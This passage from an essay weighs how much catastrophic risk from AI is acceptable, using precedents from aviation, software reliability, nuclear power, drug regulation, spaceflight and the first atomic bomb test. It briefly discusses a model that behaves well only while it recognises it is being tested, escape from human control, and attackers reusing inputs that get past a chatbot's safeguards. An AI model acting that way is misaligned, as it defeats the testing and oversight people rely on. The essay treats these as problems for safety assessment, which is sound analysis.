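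Kent found one case in which someone in charge had named a limit on acceptable risk. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped it if the chance had been above three in a million, which is 30 times Price's bound. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suspected that Compton made the figure up. Kent wanted society to agree on limits before a dangerous experiment was ready, with help from experts who had no stake in it. The same advice would apply to AI, where many of the relevant experts work for the companies developing it.

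### What is left of the boarding argument

The boarding argument is strongest as a reason to refuse risks of several per cent. Such a risk is far above every limit proposed here, including Compton's, no matter which unit we use or how we value future lives. It would still be far too high if the forecasts were a thousand times too large. AI is also a worse gamble than the plane because people have not consented to the risk and could not recover from a catastrophe.

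The argument is much weaker for setting a precise limit. Airline deaths, the rules for a waste site and the asteroid test imply limits that differ by many orders of magnitude, and a passenger's instinct about a 10% risk doesn't help us choose between one in a million and one in a billion. The argument is also a poor guide to nonlethal harms such as fraud and manipulation.

The argument's third step needs the most work. The benefits of AI could in principle justify more risk than a flight does, so people who want to stop AI development have to show that waiting would make AI safer. Hubinger's post supports them, because he wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If researchers could find a plan with more time, going ahead now means taking a risk that they might have removed. If they couldn't, a delay would postpone both the danger and the benefits,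 and the choice would be more like Bostrom's operation, except that most of the people at risk have not agreed to it.

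## Could anyone show that an AI system meets an aviation-style target?

Kent doubted anyone could show that a technology meets limits as strict as his. Aviation's target of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition is far looser, but even that is too strict to confirm by testing.

If a system fails at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). When that chance falls to 5%, engineers who have seen no failures can be 95% confident that the true rate is below r. This happens when rT is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. To show a rate below one in a billion per hour, one system would have to run without failing for about three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

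Testing many copies of a part at once shortens the test, but not enough. The world's airlines flew about 97 million hours in 2025. At that rate, even if every airliner carried the same part, it would have to go 31 years without a failure to show that it meets the target.

### Software that nobody can test for long enough

Manufacturers can estimate how often hardware will fail by measuring how often individual parts fail and multiplying the chances. This works badly for software, which doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and each one causes a failure only when a particular input triggers it. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. On average, one copy would run for 1.14 million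 years before it failed, and even with 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take about 114 years.

Engineers could try to stop testing early by predicting a program's final failure rate from how quickly it improves as they fix it. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six programs and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

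Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together on only about three runs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For very reliable programs, testing can't rule out such joint failures. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Even if the versions failed together a thousand times as often as independence implies, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures.

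Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They argue that someone who has watched a system run for a billion hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give only even odds that it will run for another billion without failing. Other evidence can improve those odds, but not by much. If a development method has produced ten good systems out of ten, the same reasoning gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next will be good. A mathematical proof can contain errors, and it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real world.

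The aviation industry dealt with this by leaving software out of the calculation. Littlewood and Strigini quote the conclusion in DO-178, the industry's software guidance, that nobody could yet estimate the probability of software errors reliably enough to base certification on it. The guidance instead requires more rigorous development and checking for software whose failure would be more dangerous. A company that had to prove by testing that its AI fails less than once in a billion hours would therefore face a requirement that aviation software does not.

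Computers have since become much faster, so engineers can simulate far more hours of use. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) welcomed this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but pointed out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the outputs is correct.

### Why airliners are reliable anyway

If nobody can prove such low failure rates in advance, aviation's record needs another explanation, and Downer (2024) offers one in *Rational Accidents*. Engineers' tests and models always simplify the world, and engineers can't know beforehand which simplifications will matter. The stricter the target, the more likely that something they overlooked will determine the real failure rate. Downer calls the resulting failures "rational accidents" because they come from reasonable but wrong beliefs (The MIT Press Reader, *What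 Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*). The FAA's assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to a fault in the 737 MAX may have been such a belief.

On this view, a calculation cannot show that a new airliner is safe enough. Airliners are reliable because manufacturers change their designs slowly, fleets fly an enormous number of hours, and investigators find what the engineers missed. The calculations are roughly right because each new aircraft closely resembles older ones whose weaknesses are already known, often from crashes. Downer concludes that other industries can't copy aviation's calculations and expect its safety, because they lack its history. His main example is nuclear power.

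The best reply is that engineers can design a system so that several modest claims together support a very strong one. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how the arrangement of a system's parts can reduce the assessment to simple arithmetic. Suppose a complicated main system has a backup so simple that it may contain no faults at all. Tests show that the main system fails 1 in 10,000 times when it has to act, and assessors put the chance that the backup contains any fault at 1 in 1,000. The chance that both fail on a given occasion is then at most 1 in 10 million. Multiplying is safer here than it is for three versions of a program, because a faultless backup works even on inputs that are difficult for the main system. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* likewise recommends systems with few interacting parts, so that analysis stays manageable.

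The aviation record also gives Downer's critics some support. Slow change did not prevent the crashes of the 737 MAX, a derivative of a much older aircraft. Airliners have also stayed safe through large changes, such as the introduction of computers that carry the pilot's commands to the wings and tail. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a 2011 paper for the claim that no commercial airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. This claim does not cover crashes caused by software that correctly followed a dangerous specification. But it suggests that careful analysis prevents accidents as well as predicting them, since engineers who calculate a failure rate may find flaws and fix them before they cause an accident.

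Downer could answer that the assessors' 1 in 1,000 is itself a judgement that may overlook something. Even so, the reply shows that confidence could come from something other than long service. General-purpose AI models lack both sources of confidence. Companies change them too quickly for any version to build up long service, and nobody has a simple, possibly faultless backup for a system that answers questions about everything. A narrower system can have such a backup, for example a switch that cuts a robot's power when someone enters its work area.

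### What a billion users can show

AI companies have one advantage over aircraft manufacturers because popular AI products gather experience extremely fast. A chatbot that holds a billion conversations a day completes three billion in three days. If none of them caused a particular harm, the company could be 95% confident that the harm occurs in fewer than one in a billion conversations. The table applies the same rule to other claims.

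| Claim, with no failures seen | Evidence needed for 95% confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a billion per hour, one system | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |
| Below 1 in a billion per hour, all the world's airliners | 3 billion hours | 31 years |
| Below 1 in 30 million per conversation, a billion a day | 90 million conversations | about 2 hours |
| Below 1 in a billion per conversation, a billion a day | 3 billion conversations | 3 days |
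| The same, if only 1% of failures come to light | 300 billion conversations | 300 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 a year for a worldwide catastrophe | 3,000 years | 3,000 years |

Companies can measure very low rates of some harms, provided that each conversation is a fairly independent trial and somebody notices when it goes wrong. For example, a company can automatically check whether a chatbot gives the wrong emergency phone number. Harm from bad medical advice is harder to measure, because the user may fall ill weeks later and never connect the illness with the conversation. A lack of reported harm could therefore mean only that nobody reported it.

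### Where the counting breaks down

Exposure to a catastrophe that affects the whole world is measured in years rather than conversations, so a year with hundreds of billions of harmless conversations still counts as only one year without a catastrophe caused by AI. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, someone who knew only that no such catastrophe had happened in the four years since ChatGPT appeared should give even odds that the next four years will pass without one. People know much more than that, but any greater confidence has to come from their other knowledge, because the record is too short to justify it.

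Attackers cause a different problem, because they don't choose their inputs at random. Suppose one request in a billion gets past a chatbot's safeguards and produces instructions for a weapon. With a billion requests a day, ordinary users would make such a request by chance about once a day. An attacker who finds one can reuse it and share it until the company blocks it. The average rate in ordinary use is almost no help in estimating how long a determined attacker would need to find one.

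Identical copies of a model can also all fail together if they receive the same misleading input. Aircraft parts wear out at different times, so one failure leaves most of the fleet flying. A billion conversations provide many trials of everyday requests, but an event that reaches every copy on the same day counts as only one trial. Another company's model may be a less useful check than expected if both models learned from similar data, because they could make similar mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

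Each model is also in use for only a short time. Littlewood and Strigini warned that any repair to a program can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. Replacing a model is a much bigger change than a repair. If a company needs 300 days of use to support a claim and replaces the model after six months, it never finishes collecting the evidence. Records from earlier models are still relevant, but only to the extent that the new model resembles them, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

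All of this assumes that a system behaves in use as it does in tests. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) lists the ability to reason about its own situation among the features that make AI hard to assess. A model that could recognise a test might behave well only while it was being tested, and a million more tests would then only measure its test behaviour more precisely. Monitoring real use would help, but it could not show how the model would behave in situations that have not yet arisen, such as a good opportunity to escape human control.

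### A certificate for a chosen failure rate

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, think regulators can apply aviation's approach to AI despite these difficulties. They criticize the world's main AI rules for requiring acceptable risk without giving a number for it or a way to check it. Their proposal has two stages.

In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest failure rate it will accept and describes the conditions under which the system must meet it. Levy and Perl insist that engineers can't derive this rate because, like a speed limit, it is a judgement about what society will tolerate. The authority has to publish the rate before testing starts.

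In the second stage, the developer tests the system with two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. For a network that recognises pedestrians, the procedure would be:

1. Take a random sample of pedestrian images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of each image, for example by adding glare or noise.
3. For each copy, record how confident the network is in its most favoured wrong answer.
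4. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, and apply a mathematical transformation if they don't.
5. Use the curve to calculate how often the wrong answer's score would cross a danger threshold.
6. Average the results over all the images and add a margin for sampling error. The network passes if the total is no higher than the authority's limit.

The tools don't require access to the network's internal workings, so an outside body could repeat the test on the finished product or an updated version. Levy and Perl illustrate the process with an automatic braking system and a target of one failure in a billion hours, which they divide among glare, scratched lenses and electronic noise. But they report no measurements from such a system and acknowledge that full validation would need a real one.

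That target is far beyond what the method can support. The margin in the last step comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. A margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence requires at least ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, images. Testing that many at a billion images a second would take about 73 years. By contrast, 4.6 billion trials with no failures would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a billion. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more because it applies to averages of any size and doesn't use the fact that failures are rare.

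The bell curve is another weak point. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, while a few thousand samples will rarely include anything beyond four. The samples can show that the middle of the curve fits, but the certificate would depend on its far end. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact answers for small collision-avoidance networks. In a test with typing errors in text, it estimated 94.44% where the true figure was 94.61%. That error is small for most purposes, but 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times one in a billion.

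The method is also harder to apply to text, because language models' scores often fail the bell-curve check. Levy and Perl suggest redefining the test conditions until the scores pass, and disclosing which conditions the certificate leaves out. A regulator would have to make sure that developers didn't certify only the easy conditions. The method starts from images the network already gets right, so a network that missed one pedestrian in a hundred on a clear day could still do well. It also excludes deliberate attacks and situations unlike those in the test.

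The method is more promising with a looser target. For a margin of one in 1,000, the same formula requires about 2.3 million images, which is feasible. The first stage is useful whatever statistical method follows it, because it stops a developer from testing a system and then deciding that the result is good enough.

### Estimating what nobody has counted

Wisakanto and colleagues address a broader set of dangers, including harms that spread through society. They start from probabilistic risk assessment, the method used in the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*.

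Wisakanto and colleagues explain why engineers can't apply the method directly to AI. An assessor of a power grid can list the generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each one fails, and work out the effect on the whole grid. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in new ways, for example by achieving its objective in a way its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing an AI system to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

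Their version therefore starts from an AI system's characteristics, such as its abilities, knowledge and tools. Assessors trace how each characteristic could lead to harm, and work backwards from possible harms to their causes. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

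It is more honest to give a broad probability band than a precise figure for an event that has never happened. Writing down the assumptions also lets critics see exactly where they disagree. Two assessors whose estimates of the risk of a cyberattack differ a hundredfold might find that they disagree only about whether the AI would have internet access, which a company can control.

But the probabilities are still judgements. If assessors have no record of similar events, putting their estimates through a workbook doesn't make them more accurate, and the total will omit any route to disaster they miss. The regulator kept the method of the *Reactor Safety Study* but stopped relying on its overall risk figure. The same could happen to a report card for AI if readers treated its total as a measurement. The assessment could still help decide where safeguards are most needed, even if the total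 is wrong, but it could not show that a system meets a one-in-a-billion target.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have pointed out a more general limit on such claims, which is that a tiny calculated risk can be smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong. The overall risk has two parts:

risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

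Suppose a safety argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it does. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. Checking the argument for mistakes would therefore make a much larger difference than improving the calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion, which would barely change the total risk.

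A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated, but a risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion and can rise by far more. Allowing for mistakes therefore usually raises a very small estimate.

Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar view about software. In 2011 they wrote that the main change they would make to their original paper would be to put more emphasis on how confident anyone can be in a claim and its assumptions. An AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct the calculation afterwards, so the estimate has to include the chance of a mistake from the beginning.

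### How aviation treats machine learning

Aviation regulators now face many of these problems in their own industry. *From Rigid Orderliness to Barely Controlled Chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025), which draws on interviews with aviation safety and AI experts, reports that the industry allows AI only in tasks unrelated to safety and bans machine learning in flight. However, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says developers used machine learning to produce the risk models in the latest standards for collision-avoidance systems. The industry probably distinguishes between using machine learning to design a system on the ground and letting a system learn in the air.

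The FAA treats the distinction between "learned" and "learning" systems as crucial. Engineers can assess a learned system before it enters service, because it stays fixed afterwards, and they can assess each new version again. A learning system keeps changing in use, and the FAA considers how to assure its safety a research question. Even learned systems don't fit the existing rules. Engineers normally trace each piece of software to a requirement that explains why it is there, but nobody can do this for the thousands of numerical weights in a neural network. The FAA plans to start with uses where failures would do little harm, such as small drones and minor aircraft functions, and move to more critical ones as experience grows.

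Researchers have begun to work out what the most critical uses would require. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, examines a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after landing. The system has three cameras, each with a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position and angle. Because a failure could be catastrophic, the study assigns the system the highest of aviation's five levels of rigour.

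Paul and colleagues set out an argument that the system's requirements capture what people want from it, that it meets those requirements, and that nothing else in it can do unacceptable harm. Each step needs its own evidence. They do not try to prove a failure rate. Since they can't rule out a wrong answer from a network, they add safeguards around the network. A filter rejects images unlike those in the training data, and the flight computer announces a failure if the three sets of estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

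The network they used is tiny by modern standards and works on images reduced to 128 pixels. Its developers trained it on about 179,000 pictures from a flight simulator and tested it on about 26,000. Even a perfect score on that test would support a claim of no better than about one failure per 8,800 images. The network's average squared error was four to six times as large at night as in other conditions. If all three cameras used this network, they might make the same mistake in the dark, and the flight computer would receive three estimates that agreed. The protection therefore depends on errors being independent, which Butler and Finelli found very hard to establish. Paul and colleagues consider the approach promising but say it needs more work, and the FAA has not adopted it as policy.

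Europe is further ahead in writing rules. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). They cover AI that assists people or works alongside them, and set general standards for safety assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular parts of aviation. EASA has also extended its preparatory work to more advanced automation, including operations with no human user present.

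The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began evaluating SMART, an AI-based system for managing airspace and routes, before critics were satisfied that it was safe. The trial is around Washington, and the FAA plans to use the system more widely. In October 2026, 25 Democratic members of Congress asked for a pause until officials explained how SMART works, according to *FAA Must Pause Use of AI-Based SMART ATC System, Lawmakers Say* (Daleo, 2026). They complained of an "egregious lack of transparency" about its testing and said that air traffic controllers had no part in its design. A few days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked Congress's watchdog to review the system. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reports that they feared it could "hallucinate safety-critical information".

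These accusations come from the opposition party and do not establish that SMART is dangerous. But the dispute does show that aviation has no single safety standard that could be applied to AI. Hayes and Skogstad found that aircraft manufacturers work by certification and compliance, whereas air traffic management relies more on judging risks as they arise, in conditions that one expert called "barely controlled chaos". The lawmakers also reportedly want answers that have little to do with a one-in-a-billion target: how the FAA tested SMART, why it left out the controllers, and who will be accountable if the system contributes to an unsafe situation.

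## Would nuclear power, medicine or spaceflight be a better yardstick?

Planes, drugs, reactors and spacecraft have to meet different standards, so anyone who picks one as a model for AI is also choosing how to count the harm and whether benefits can justify it. After Hubinger put the chance of human extinction above 10%, Axios wrote that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from "a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor". That is true of the plane and the reactor, but a patient with an otherwise fatal leukaemia may accept a transplant with a risk of death above 10%, because the alternative is worse.

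### Nuclear power: worse accidents must be rarer

Nuclear engineers had to set limits for disasters that nobody had seen, so their methods may suit an AI catastrophe better than airline statistics do. In the 1960s Frank Farmer, who worked on reactor safety at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, objected to judging a reactor only by its worst credible accident, because smaller accidents are much more likely. He proposed a limit on how often accidents of each size could happen. This limit, now known as Farmer's curve, allows an accident with twice the consequences about half as often.

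Suppose the curve allows an accident that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years. It then allows one that kills 10,000 people once in a million years, because both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year. If extended to the world's 8.2 billion people, the curve would allow extinction about once in 820 billion years.

Many people consider one disaster that kills 1,000 worse than 1,000 separate deaths, so they would want a steeper curve. If an accident had to be four times rarer whenever the deaths doubled, the limit on extinction would be 82 million times stricter, while the limit on an accident that kills 10,000 would be only 100 times stricter. Farmer's curve is therefore much more useful for comparing reactor accidents than for setting a limit on extinction, because that limit depends almost entirely on the slope.

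Britain also limits the risk to each individual. According to Koessler and colleagues, its nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The lower figure is close to the Health and Safety Executive's estimate of the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. The Executive also put a 20-year-old British man's chance of dying within a year at about 1 in 1,100, so a plant at the upper limit would have raised his risk by 11%. New power stations had to meet a tighter limit of 1 in 100,000, according to The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'*.

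Limits on individual risk work badly for a danger that could kill everyone at once. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction each year, each person's risk would be at the British maximum, but humanity would have about a 1% chance of dying out each century.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors to use numerical targets for nuclear accidents, but these are not legal limits, and operators may work with their own targets. The regulator's targets grew out of policy statements and arguments at public inquiries, and no country has held a comparable inquiry into how much risk from AI is tolerable.

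The United States compares the risk from reactors with other risks. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that an average person near a plant already faces. A second goal applies the same percentage to deaths from cancer. Many people in the industry had wanted 1%. If someone's risk of accidental death is about 1 in 2,000 a year, the first goal allows a reactor to add 1 in 2 million. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that the 0.1% is a share of other risks, not the maximum chance of a fatal accident. Confusing the two would make the goal about 2,000 times looser.

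The goals were not binding, but they influenced later decisions, such as when to require improvements at existing plants. American nuclear operators also have their liability for accidents capped by the 1957 Price-Anderson Act, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). Anyone who wants AI companies to meet nuclear standards would have to decide whether to cap those companies' liability too, which could leave victims or taxpayers to pay for the remaining damage.

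In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. He told it to reconsider the assumption that even tiny doses of radiation carry some risk, and the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". If AI's limit were tied to the nuclear one, a change in energy policy could loosen it even if no one had learned anything new about AI.

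### Stuart Russell's reactor comparison

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wants developers to prove that their systems are safe enough, as reactor operators must. He told US senators in a written statement that developers should have to demonstrate this rigorously to regulators. Published accounts differ on the number he would count as safe enough.

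Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, quotes Russell as reasoning that if we accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, puts the meltdown figure at 1 in a million. In December 2025 testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell compared AI with asteroids instead of reactors and said people would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year. His limit on extinction is therefore fairly consistent, although the reactor figure behind it varies tenfold between reports.

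Both reactor figures are much stricter than the American design requirement in *Affirmative safety*, which is that core damage should be expected less than once in 10,000 years. Part of the difference may be that the figures cover different events, since a containment building can stop a damaged core from releasing much radioactivity. Designers of some newer reactors also calculate far lower rates than the rules require. But if Russell had started from 1 in 10,000 and made the same adjustment for extinction, his limit would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

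That adjustment is also surprisingly small. Russell wants extinction to be only 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown. If a meltdown would eventually kill 1,000 people, extinction would kill about 8 million times as many. Applying Farmer's curve to his figure of 1 in 10 million for a meltdown would put the limit for extinction at about 1 in 82 trillion.

Russell's estimates of how far AI exceeds his limit also depend on the period over which the risk is measured. Whitworth quotes him as saying that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, while Koch reports a factor of 10 million. The larger factor comes from dividing a 10% risk, with no period attached, by a limit of 1 in 100 million a year. Spreading the 10% evenly over a century would give a factor of about 100,000. AI would far exceed his limit either way, so these corrections matter little to his argument that companies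 taking a 10% risk should not go ahead, though they would matter a great deal to a regulator who had to specify the limit.

### Medicine: approval for a particular use

Drug regulators don't set one maximum risk for all medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular condition, dose and group of patients. A risk of fatal side effects that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable in a cancer drug.

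The same drug can even be acceptable for one use and unacceptable for another. Around 1960, pregnant women in many countries took thalidomide for morning sickness, and thousands of their children had severe birth defects. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict precautions to keep it away from anyone who might be pregnant. The drug was still just as dangerous to a fetus, but the FDA was judging a different benefit and a different group of patients.

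This approach needs much less evidence about rare harms than aviation's design targets do. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. Rarer side effects may appear after approval, when far more people take the drug. Regulators accept this uncertainty because they have also measured the drug's benefit, and because they can restrict or withdraw it if doctors report problems.

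The FDA assesses the risk of a medical device by multiplying the chance that it malfunctions, the chance that a malfunction harms the patient, and the number of patients exposed, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). For example, if 1 in 10,000 devices malfunctions, a tenth of malfunctions cause harm, and 200,000 patients have the device, about two patients will be harmed. The FDA can then judge whether that is too many, given what the device does.

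A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent of an approved condition or dose. The same model might help one person write a letter and another plan an attack, so there is no single benefit to weigh against its risks. A drug's benefits and side effects also usually fall on the same patient, while someone who misuses a model can harm people who have never used it. Antibiotics are a closer parallel, since overusing them breeds resistant bacteria that endanger everyone. But weighing benefits and risks for one patient is a poor way to address that problem too.

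Medicine is a better model for AI with a defined job, such as reading scans. A trial could compare patients whose doctors use the system with patients whose doctors don't, and measure the benefits and harms together. Levy and Perl note that society has not agreed on an acceptable failure rate for AI in work such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, and has no accident record from which to derive one. Trials could supply some of the missing evidence, but the public would still have to decide which errors to tolerate.

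### Spaceflight: consent on board, strict limits on the ground

American rules for commercial spaceflight treat people who choose the risk differently from those who don't. Under licensing rules that the FAA adopted in 2020, the total risk to the public from a launch may not exceed 0.0001 expected deaths or serious injuries, or one per 10,000 launches. The risk to any one member of the public must also stay below 1 in a million per launch.

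The rules set no such limit for passengers. The company must tell them in writing what the dangers are and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and they must consent before they fly. Congress has banned most new FAA rules to protect people on board, and in 2024 it extended the ban until 2028. NASA, which buys seats for its astronauts, set its own limit of a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission to the International Space Station. That is about 3,700 times the casualty risk the FAA allows for one person on the ground.

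This distinction would be useful for AI. An adult might knowingly accept the risk that an experimental AI agent will delete their files or waste their money, while the developer would have to meet a strict limit on harm to everyone else. But a billion people clicking "agree" is less meaningful consent than a handful of spaceflight passengers accepting the risk after a detailed briefing.

Launch companies can also choose a flight path that avoids cities and destroy a rocket that strays from it. An AI company can similarly withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but Raman and colleagues point out that it can't recall an open-weight model, which other people can download and run themselves. If the danger is a worldwide catastrophe, the public can't be kept at a safe distance.

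### The limit that Arthur Compton may have set

The best-known precedent for limiting a risk to everyone at once concerns the chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. Kent found a limit of three in a million attributed to Compton. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so this limit would have allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths from a single test.

There are good reasons to doubt the number. It comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, 14 years after the test, based on an interview with Compton. In her account, the limit was three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* gives Compton's estimate as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure.

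It is also unclear how anyone could have calculated such a probability. A Los Alamos report from 1946 compared the energy that a nuclear reaction in the air would release with the energy it would lose, which gives a safety margin, not a probability. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton mentioned no numerical limit. He recalled agreeing that nobody should build the bomb without a reliable finding that it could not ignite the air or the sea. Bethe also suspected that Compton had made the figure up, so it is weak evidence that anyone used a numerical limit at the time.

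Even if the story is true, Compton would have been choosing a limit for everyone on Earth, without their consent, in a secret wartime project. That makes it a poor precedent, though AI company leaders who decide privately how much risk to take are in a similar position. The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology call the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control the "Compton constant". They want AI companies to calculate it, but someone would still have to decide how high a probability is acceptable.

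### How the choice of industry can decide the answer

Suppose everyone agreed that AI had a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction each year. Whether that is acceptable would depend on which limit they borrowed:

| Limit, applied to extinction | Largest chance it allows | Would 1 in a million pass? |
|---|---|---|
| British maximum for one person's yearly risk | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Compton's reported limit for one test | 3 in a million | Yes |
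| British "broadly acceptable" yearly risk | 1 in a million | Only just |
| American goal for accidental deaths near a reactor | 1 in 2 million | No, 2 times too high |
| Russell's looser yearly limit | 1 in 100 million | No, 100 times too high |
| Farmer's curve, from the example above | 1 in 820 billion | No, 820,000 times too high |
| American limit on public casualties per launch, applied once a year | 1 in 82 trillion | No, 82 million times too high |

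The top and bottom rows both come from a limit of 1 in 10,000. The British limit applies to the risk to one person, while the launch limit applies to the expected number of casualties among everyone. For a risk that would kill all 8.2 billion people, this difference alone makes the launch limit 8.2 billion times stricter. Someone could therefore cite a respectable precedent for either approving or condemning this AI.

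Choosing an industry doesn't settle which risk limit to use. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that Chauncey Starr, who compared voluntary and involuntary risks, proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of 1 death per 10,000 people a year and a design target of 1 per 100 million. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists a Dutch limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for existing facilities and 1 in a million for new ones, as well as a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for Canadian dams. An AI company could argue for the looser limit given to existing facilities because millions of people already rely on its models.

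Writers also draw on different parts of an industry's history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Their examples included the secrecy of the first bomb project, deterrence between rival powers, arms control treaties and the regulation of power stations, which lead to very different policies. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, for instance by showing what won't work. International inspectors can track uranium but would find it much harder to track software. That is a good reason to learn from nuclear history, but a numerical limit needs a closer match because it depends on what people are counting and what they get in return.

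Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of being selective in another way, by comparing AI's dangers with those of the nuclear age but discarding the safety limits that came out of it. They also object to accepting AI whenever it performs as well as an average person, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This objection is strong for weapons and power grids, their main concern, but weaker for a task such as driving, where researchers can count the harm that people and machines cause.

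A more defensible approach is to start with the harm and then look for an industry that deals with a similar one. Russell has asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*. The table matches each precedent with the kind of AI risk it fits best.

| Precedent | Unit | Who bears the risk | Who consents | Evidence available | AI risk it fits best |
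|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Flight or flight hour | Mostly passengers and crew | Passengers, by choosing to fly | Decades of flights and accident investigations | Frequent, countable harms, such as robotaxi crashes |
| Nuclear power | Plant-year, or one person's year | Workers, neighbours and sometimes whole regions | Governments, on the public's behalf | Few accidents, so mostly calculations | Rare, large accidents, such as AI disabling a power grid |
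| Medicines | Patient treated for a defined condition | Mostly the patient | The patient, once a regulator has approved the drug | Controlled trials, then reports of side effects | Defined uses with a measurable benefit, such as reading scans |
| Commercial spaceflight | Launch | People on board and the public below | Only the people on board | Few crewed flights, plus calculations of where debris would fall | Experimental products that could also harm bystanders |
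| First atomic bomb test | One test | Everyone | Nobody outside the project | Theory and calculation | Permanent loss of control over a superintelligence |

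## How do AI companies and regulators decide how much risk is too much?

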